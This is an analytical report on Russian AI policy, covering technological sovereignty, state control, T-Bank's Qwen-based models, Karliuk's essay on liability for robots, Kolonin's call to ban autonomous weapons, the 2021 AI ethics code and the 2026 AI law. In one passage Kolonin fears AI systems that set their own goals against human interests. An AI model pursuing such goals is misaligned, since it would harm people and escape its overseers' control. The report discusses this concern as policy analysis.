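RIAC has published on technology since 2022, but much less of that work concerns Russian AI policy than Working Paper 44 did. In a summary on RIAC's technology page, the foreign policy analyst Dmitry Trenin suggests that Russia and China could form the core of a new coalition to counter "hegemonic powers". Other summaries there describe a global consensus on AI breaking up into rival regulatory philosophies, and multinational companies and states competing over the rules. These themes resemble Karelov's, but none amounts to a position on how Russia should develop AI.

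The most substantial item is *'Rewiring': Artificial Intelligence and Power in Global Politics*, a report for the Valdai Discussion Club by Timofey Bordachev, Anna Sytnik and colleagues. Bordachev, the club's programme director and a RIAC member, introduces it on RIAC's website. He describes the writers as young authors from Russia and China who met through a Valdai programme in 2024 and 2025. Sytnik, of St Petersburg State University, led the team and wrote the introduction, the fifth chapter and the recommendations. Maria Bazlutskaya, Yury Kolotaev and Marina Krynzhina, who all work at Russian institutions, each wrote a chapter, as did Nan Hao, a fellow with the Ploughshares Fund and Horizon 2045.

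Bordachev's introduction concerns AI's effect on the power of states in general. It does not mention Russia's strategy, its regulation or technological sovereignty. He calls the report "academically neutral" and considers nearly all other publications on the subject corporate or state propaganda. That is a strong claim from someone who helped to produce the report, and Valdai is hardly a neutral host. According to HSE, a Moscow university, Putin called for "sovereign AI" at a Valdai Club meeting, arguing that most AI platforms are foreign. RIAC reproduced the introduction from Valdai, so it is weak evidence of RIAC's own views.

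### The case for sovereignty

Sanctions are the strongest argument for Putin's position. In 2022 Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended deliveries and support in Russia, and TSMC stopped shipping Russian-designed chips. More than 300,000 processors for the Russian company Baikal Electronics were stuck in Taiwan, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* (2026). Whatever one thinks of the invasion that caused this, the Russian government has good reason to avoid relying on foreign suppliers again.

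Another argument for technological sovereignty is control of data, since a ministry that sends documents to a foreign company's model has to trust both the company and its home government. Khan (2025), in *Russia Says AI Will Create a New 'Nuclear Club' of Global Powers*, expected Moscow to keep foreign models away from state and sensitive information. The law of July 2026 gave the Russian government the power to do so in the areas it chooses.

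Such aims are common outside Russia too. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) lists security, resilience, economic competitiveness and the inclusion of local languages and cultures among the often legitimate reasons for pursuing AI sovereignty. It treats sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions, which do not require complete self-sufficiency, and warns that governments can also use sovereignty as a cover for protectionism. By this standard, Russia only has to be able to keep its important systems running if a supplier leaves.

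In Gateway House's *The Kremlin* (2026), Raveena Shivashankar argues that Russia has largely achieved technological sovereignty, and calls the result a "functioning, sovereign AI ecosystem". Sberbank and Yandex both launched language models in 2023, after Western services became unavailable. The state paid for much of the industry's growth. Its technology hub, Skolkovo, offers promising companies full tax exemption and grants of up to $5 million, and state bodies invest directly in others. Gateway House is not a disinterested observer, because it published a joint report with RIAC in 2026, but Russian companies and hospitals clearly do have domestic AI products.

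### The objection from state control

Ignatov and Kerimi (2025), in *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, worry about who benefits. "Securitised" comes from a theory in which a government "securitises" an issue by presenting it as a threat serious enough to justify breaking the normal rules. They examined eight things a country needs for AI sovereignty, including data governance, computing power, electricity and a digitally literate population. They judged that by early 2025 Russian officials already treated six of the eight as security matters, and they expected officials to do the same with the other two, the governance of algorithms and the general regulatory framework.

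They predicted more restrictions in the name of sovereignty, a larger role for the FSB and the media regulator Roskomnadzor, and less room for developers outside the state's control. Ignatov works at a Russian presidential academy in Moscow, so the prediction came partly from inside Russia. Later events fit it well. In 2026 Putin put the head of the FSB on the presidential AI commission, and the new AI law gave security agencies a part in approving models. Shivashankar notes in the same Gateway House article that "trusted" models must pass an official security check and then get preference in state purchasing.

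Ignatov and Kerimi cite a 2024 article by Zinovieva on RIAC's website to show that Russia is moving control of technology from business to the state. Their budget figures are less reliable than their account of institutions. They give 5.2 billion roubles for AI in 2024 and 1.145 trillion for the federal AI programme in 2025, a 220-fold rise. The larger figure comes from an article on digital spending in general, so it probably covers far more than AI.

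State control can also damage the companies that sovereignty depends on. Oleg Tinkov, the founder of what is now T-Bank, criticised the invasion of Ukraine and says the government then pressured him into selling his 35% stake. Kiselev points to Iran, where sanctions helped local versions of Amazon and Uber grow in the 2010s until members of the elite seized them and many entrepreneurs gave up. He also recalls the historian Loren Graham telling Russian leaders at a Sberbank event in 2016, "You want the milk without the cow." Graham meant they wanted new technology without the property rights and independent courts that allow inventors to profit from it.

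### Chinese models in Russian products

Russian AI products can still depend on foreign technology. T-Bank built its T-lite and T-Pro language models on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained them further on Russian data. The bank says this saves up to 90% of the cost of building a model from scratch. According to the Russia Program, some Yandex and Sberbank models are reportedly also built on Chinese models, although the evidence is weaker than for T-Bank, which publishes the details. In a 2024 survey by K2 Cyber Security, 30% of companies said replacing imported software had in practice meant swapping Western products for Chinese ones.

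Government rules encouraged companies to adapt foreign open-source programs and register them as Russian. A register of Russian software, which took effect in 2016, gave listed products an advantage in state purchasing. Its rules limited foreign ownership and licence payments abroad but did not restrict open-source code, whatever its origin. Officials only began to close this loophole with new rules in 2025 and 2026.

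Using an open model creates less dependence on a foreign supplier than using a cloud service. Once a Russian bank has downloaded Qwen, Alibaba cannot switch the model off, and the bank can keep its data on its own computers. But the bank relies on Alibaba to keep publishing better versions, and it still needs foreign chips. Chinese factories have declined to make Russian-designed processors for fear of American sanctions. Russia has therefore gained some ability to run AI without foreign suppliers, but much less ability to develop it.

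Karelov's forecast looks half right. He was right that lagging countries would end up depending on one of the two leaders, and his idea of entanglement describes a "Russian" model built on a Chinese one rather well. But he also expected the leaders to stop others from copying their technology and to extract data from their colonies. Chinese companies have instead given away capable models, which Russians can use without sending data to China.

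## What did RIAC authors say about AI ethics and law, and how does the ethics code compare?

Two essays in Working Paper 44 deal with ethics and law. Maksim Karliuk (also spelled Karlyuk) asked who should be liable when a self-learning machine causes harm, and left the question open. Anton Kolonin called for a ban on autonomous weapons and for AI that outsiders can inspect. The 2021 ethics code partly answers Karliuk's question by always making a person or company responsible, but it does not settle which one. The code covers only civilian AI, so it does not address Kolonin's proposed ban. RIAC itself does not appear to have commented on the code.

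### Karliuk on liability

Karliuk, then a research fellow at the HSE–Skolkovo Institute for Law and Development, begins with the trolley problem, which asks whether you would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Driverless cars may face a similar choice between passengers and pedestrians. Mercedes representatives had said its cars would put passengers first. Germany's transport ministry replied that choosing between lives on such criteria would be illegal and that the manufacturer would be liable in any case. Karliuk also asks what would stop China from making cars sacrifice the person with the lowest social credit score, since face recognition could identify everyone on the road.

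Karliuk's legal argument is that modern law relies on people being able to predict the results of what they do, but a system that learns from the outside world can act in ways its makers could not have predicted. It can also act independently of its operator, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. His example is the car, but a delivery robot that knocks down a passer-by is a simpler one. He considers several ways existing law might deal with the problem.

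The simplest option is to treat the robot as property. Unlike ordinary property, a robot can act against its owner's will, but so can an animal, and Article 137 of Russia's Civil Code applies the general rules on property to animals. Article 1064 would then govern the injury, and whoever caused the harm would have to compensate the victim in full. In the Russian text of Working Paper 44, Karliuk specifies that this person is the machine's owner, which here is the shop. The English translation omits this detail.

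Karliuk sees several limits to the comparison with animals. Prosecutors could not use it, because criminal law does not allow reasoning by analogy. The rules are also designed for pets, which normally do no harm. Some scholars would apply the stricter rules for wild animals to more advanced systems, but someone would have to decide which robots count as wild, and the risk of large, unpredictable claims might slow the technology's introduction. Another weakness, which Karliuk does not mention, is that Article 1064 generally releases defendants who can prove they were not at fault. The owner of a robot that behaved unpredictably might well be able to prove this.

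Another option is to make the robot a legal person, like a company. Karliuk shows that this status is flexible. New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui River in 2017, and India's Supreme Court recognised the Sikh holy book, the Guru Granth Sahib, as a legal person in 2000. Courts hold companies liable without asking whether they have free will, so a robot would not need free will either. But a company's actions always originate with people, even if nobody can say exactly which ones, whereas the robot's decision to swerve into the passer-by may not originate with any person. It is also unclear what the robot would use to pay compensation.

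Article 1079 covers "sources of increased danger", such as vehicles and machinery. Those who use them must pay for any harm unless they prove that it resulted from force majeure or that the victim intended it. This rule suits an injured passer-by best, because the user can't cite a robot's unpredictability as a defence. Karliuk objects that nobody has settled which AI systems are dangerous enough to qualify. A driverless car presumably would, while a small robot moving at walking pace might not. This problem is less serious than the others, since parliament could list the systems that qualify.

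Karliuk does not choose between these options. He reports the view that there is no fundamental reason why autonomous systems should not be liable for their own actions, but doubts whether this is necessary or desirable yet. Making programmers or users liable might work better, though it could slow innovation. He ends by asking what goals AI development should serve and, in the Russian text only, whose interests should come first. He suggests that good answers would prevent a repeat of a 17th-century Russian case in which a goat was exiled to Siberia for its actions.

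The essay also describes more practical ideas from abroad. In 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on robotics that proposed either liability without fault or liability for whoever could have reduced the risk, which compulsory insurance and a compensation fund could support. Karliuk does not recommend this scheme for Russia, although it would help the passer-by more than any other idea in his essay.

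### Kolonin and autonomous weapons

Kolonin, a lecturer at Novosibirsk State University and founder of the AI project Aigents, was more willing to make recommendations. His essay for the Russian International Affairs Council, titled *Artificial Intelligence* in English, began with the threats. He argued that AI can be dangerous without being very intelligent. An assassin drone, which someone could make on a 3D printer, needs only an autonomous system that processes a lot of data quickly. He also feared an arms race in autonomous weapons, mass exclusion from work, and household or industrial systems that set their own goals against human interests. He thought researchers had not yet grasped the scale of this last danger.

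Besides state funding and open code, Kolonin wanted an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with measures to enforce it. He also wanted governments to agree on rules for the openness of algorithms, so that international bodies, national agencies and private individuals could audit them independently. He had a stake in some of this, since his examples of how to open up AI are Aigents and SingularityNET, the open-source platform where he worked as an architect.

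The Russian government opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, and its diplomats have argued in talks at the United Nations that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Dmitry Sheftelovich, another contributor to Working Paper 44, explained that the talks had produced no obligations by early 2018 because states could not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, some air and missile defence systems already fitted the possible definitions, and governments did not want to give up a promising technology. He thought there were strategic as well as moral reasons for limits, because such weapons could escalate a conflict beyond anyone's control. But inspectors cannot monitor program code the way they can monitor cruise missile exports.

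RIAC, which the foreign ministry helped to found, was therefore willing to publish Kolonin's demand even though Russian diplomats reject it, but only as his personal view.

### What the ethics code contains

The AI Alliance, a group of large Russian companies, wrote the code with support from the government's Analytical Center and the economic development ministry, according to the alliance's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council* (2021). Its members signed the code on 26 October 2021, along with other companies and research organisations. The code is voluntary, but it had the Kremlin's support from the start. The AI Alliance reported that Sergey Kiriyenko, the first deputy head of the presidential administration, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko attended the signing.

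The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* applies to "AI actors", a wide term that takes in developers, data providers, manufacturers, operators, customers and even the people who write regulations. It has six main principles:

- the interests and rights of human beings come first;
- those who create and use AI must recognise their responsibility;
- humans always answer for the consequences;
- AI should serve its intended purpose and go where it will benefit people;
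- developing the technology matters more than competition;
- information about what AI can do, and its risks, should be as open and reliable as possible.

Some of the detailed rules are strict on paper. The code prohibits anyone from designing, testing or using a system capable of purposefully harming people's health, their property or the environment. Under the code, developers also should not build systems that deliberately weaken human cognitive abilities. Other rules are much softer, and the code only "encourages" signatories to assess risks, share information about security flaws or tell users that they are dealing with a machine. The code covers only matters that the law does not already regulate.

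Signatories appoint an ethics officer, preferably when they join and otherwise within two months. They may also set up internal ethics commissions. A central commission considers applications and keeps a public register of members. The code contains no penalties, but others may take membership into account when they decide whom to support. This could be a good reason to sign for a company that wants state money.

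The AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) referred to Russian legislation. A later English version refers instead to "national legislation and international rules" and leaves blank the name of the body running the commission. The alliance probably adapted the code so that foreign organisations could use it.

### Signatures and compliance

A copy of the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* website saved in April 2026 lists 1,294 signatories. The code had about 30 at the end of 2021 and just over 400 in mid-2024. Then 423 organisations, around a third of the 2026 total, joined at a single technology congress in September 2024, which DataGuidance also recorded. Joining is evidently easy, and the total is weak evidence of how companies behave.

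There is little evidence on whether signatories comply with the code. The commission has a working group that draws up criteria for compliance and is supposed to check signatories against them. Anyone can also send the commission an example of unethical AI and receive a reply. But the site's long list of news items is mostly about signing ceremonies and includes no report of a signatory breaking the code.

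The commission is not very independent either. Its chairman, Andrey Neznamov, runs a centre at Sberbank, which belongs to the alliance that wrote the code. Its members include staff of Yandex and the telephone companies MTS and Beeline. These companies understand the technology, but their staff are helping to judge their own employers. *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*, a peer-reviewed article about Russia, describes the whole approach as unenforceable principles that the industry applies to itself.

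The commission has done some useful work, including recommendations on the transparency of algorithms and on the trolley problem in driverless cars, the question that opens Karliuk's essay. Its members include Vladislav Arkhipov, a law professor in St Petersburg. Karliuk took the proposals to treat robots like animals or legal persons from a 2017 article that Arkhipov wrote with Viktor Naumov.

### How far the code meets the 2018 concerns

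| Concern | Raised by | What the code provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Karliuk | A person or organisation is always responsible | Who pays, and whether they need insurance |
| Biased algorithms | Karliuk | Checks for intentional discrimination | A firm duty to find unintended bias |
| Secret algorithms | Both | Reliable information for users | Access to trade secrets |
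| Independent audit | Kolonin | Outside risk assessment, encouraged in critical cases | Any right to demand one |
| Open code | Kolonin | Encouragement for public libraries and models | Any duty to open closed systems |
| Systems with their own goals | Kolonin | Human supervision; state control of "general" AI | How the state would exercise control |
| Autonomous weapons | Kolonin | Nothing | Everything |

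The code rules out one of Karliuk's options for liability, which is to hold the machine itself responsible. Signatories may not hand moral choice or responsibility to a machine, so the delivery robot cannot be held responsible for knocking someone down. Under the code, responsibility should match each participant's role and influence on the damage. But the robot's maker, the software company and the shop could each argue that the others had more influence. The code only encourages signatories to work out who is responsible, and gives the passer-by no way to settle the dispute.

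The rule on discrimination only partly addresses the problem Karliuk described. He worried that systems would absorb society's stereotypes as they learn, without anyone intending it. The code asks signatories to verify that their data and methods involve no *intentional* discrimination, but only encourages them to use tools that detect other kinds. It also exempts companies that openly declare they treat groups of users differently.

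The code also leaves a gap around trade secrets. Karliuk describes an American defendant who received a long prison sentence partly because of an algorithm's estimate of the risk of reoffending. The appeal failed, and the defendant never saw the algorithm's criteria because they were a trade secret. The code would not have helped, because its outside risk assessments must also protect the developer's trade secrets.

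The code is most ambitious on general AI, where it goes further than many company codes by calling for state control. This partly addresses Kolonin's fear of systems with their own goals. But he wanted researchers to find ways to control those goals, and a state agency cannot control them if nobody knows how.

### Ethics as competition between states

The code also has a foreign policy purpose. The closest Russian academic treatment of this subject comes from outside RIAC, though one might have expected the council to take an interest. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, Pomozova and Litvak (2025) point out that most states' AI policies include sections on ethics, which reveal different ideas of what is right. Debates about AI ethics therefore become a contest between states over whose terms prevail. They think Russia could compete despite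 its technological lag.

The alliance appears to be seeking foreign support for the code. *From Principles to Practice*, a promotional article, reports that more than 50 of the roughly 900 signatories in 2025 were international companies. Fifteen foreign companies joined at a Russia–Africa forum, and Iran signed a memorandum on AI ethics. The code's international expert council, which is preparing a document on how different cultures interpret ethical principles, has 40 members from 23 countries, 12 of them African. It has no members from the United States or China. Most of the code's foreign support comes from countries that do not build the leading AI models.

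In Russia, the ethics institutions have become more traditional. The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council* page lists a Russian Orthodox archpriest as a member of a newer advisory body. Signatories to the code were already asked to preserve "moral, spiritual and cultural values".

### From legal experiments to the 2026 law

Russia's first binding rules on AI were exemptions from existing law. In 2020 parliament approved a five-year trial regime for AI in Moscow and then a general law on legal experiments with digital technology. That August the government adopted a concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024. These measures followed the national strategy's call for testing under looser rules. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*, see a worldwide preference for flexible rules over a single set for everyone. All three work for Sberbank,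 which benefits from flexible rules.

A federal law on AI might have settled Karliuk's question. mv.legal's *Russia Unveils New AI Bill* describes an early draft that covered liability, labelling and intellectual property and was due to take effect in September 2027. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the president's council on civil legislation criticised the original version. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the drafters had dropped compulsory labels for AI content and left copyright and liability to later rules.

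The State Duma passed the bill on 8 July, and the law appeared in its final form on 26 July. Its main provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on "sovereign" and "national" models follow on 1 March 2027.

According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), only developers of sovereign and national models still have specific duties. They must make the model secure, set rules for its operation and keep technical documentation. The models must also comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure that the government has yet to establish. Users may label audio and video made with a large model, and websites with more than 500,000 Russian visitors a day must give them the means to do so.

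The final text of the law takes up one of the issues postponed in June by allowing developers of sovereign and national models to train them on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely accessible. The law is mainly a measure to support Russian developers, and it gives them certainty about their training data. It leaves out liability, which was also postponed, so injured people do not yet have similar certainty about compensation.

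Kirill Chernovol makes a similar criticism in the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026). The law endorses risk-based regulation but defines no risk levels, and it does not specify who must take which precautions or who is responsible for damage. The European Union, Vietnam and Kazakhstan already classify AI systems by risk. The law also covers only large foundation models, which make up about 17% of the world AI market, so small and specialised systems remain unregulated. A delivery robot that navigates with a small model would fall outside the law, and if it caused damage, a court would presumably have to apply the Civil Code articles that Karliuk discussed in 2018.

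RIAC does not appear to have commented on this law either. More legislation is likely, since Putin has asked for legal limits on AI agents. Policing and state security will need separate federal laws or presidential acts, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. For now, a Russian defendant challenging an algorithm's role in a criminal case would have to rely on general laws on criminal procedure, policing and personal data, which lawmakers did not write with AI in mind.
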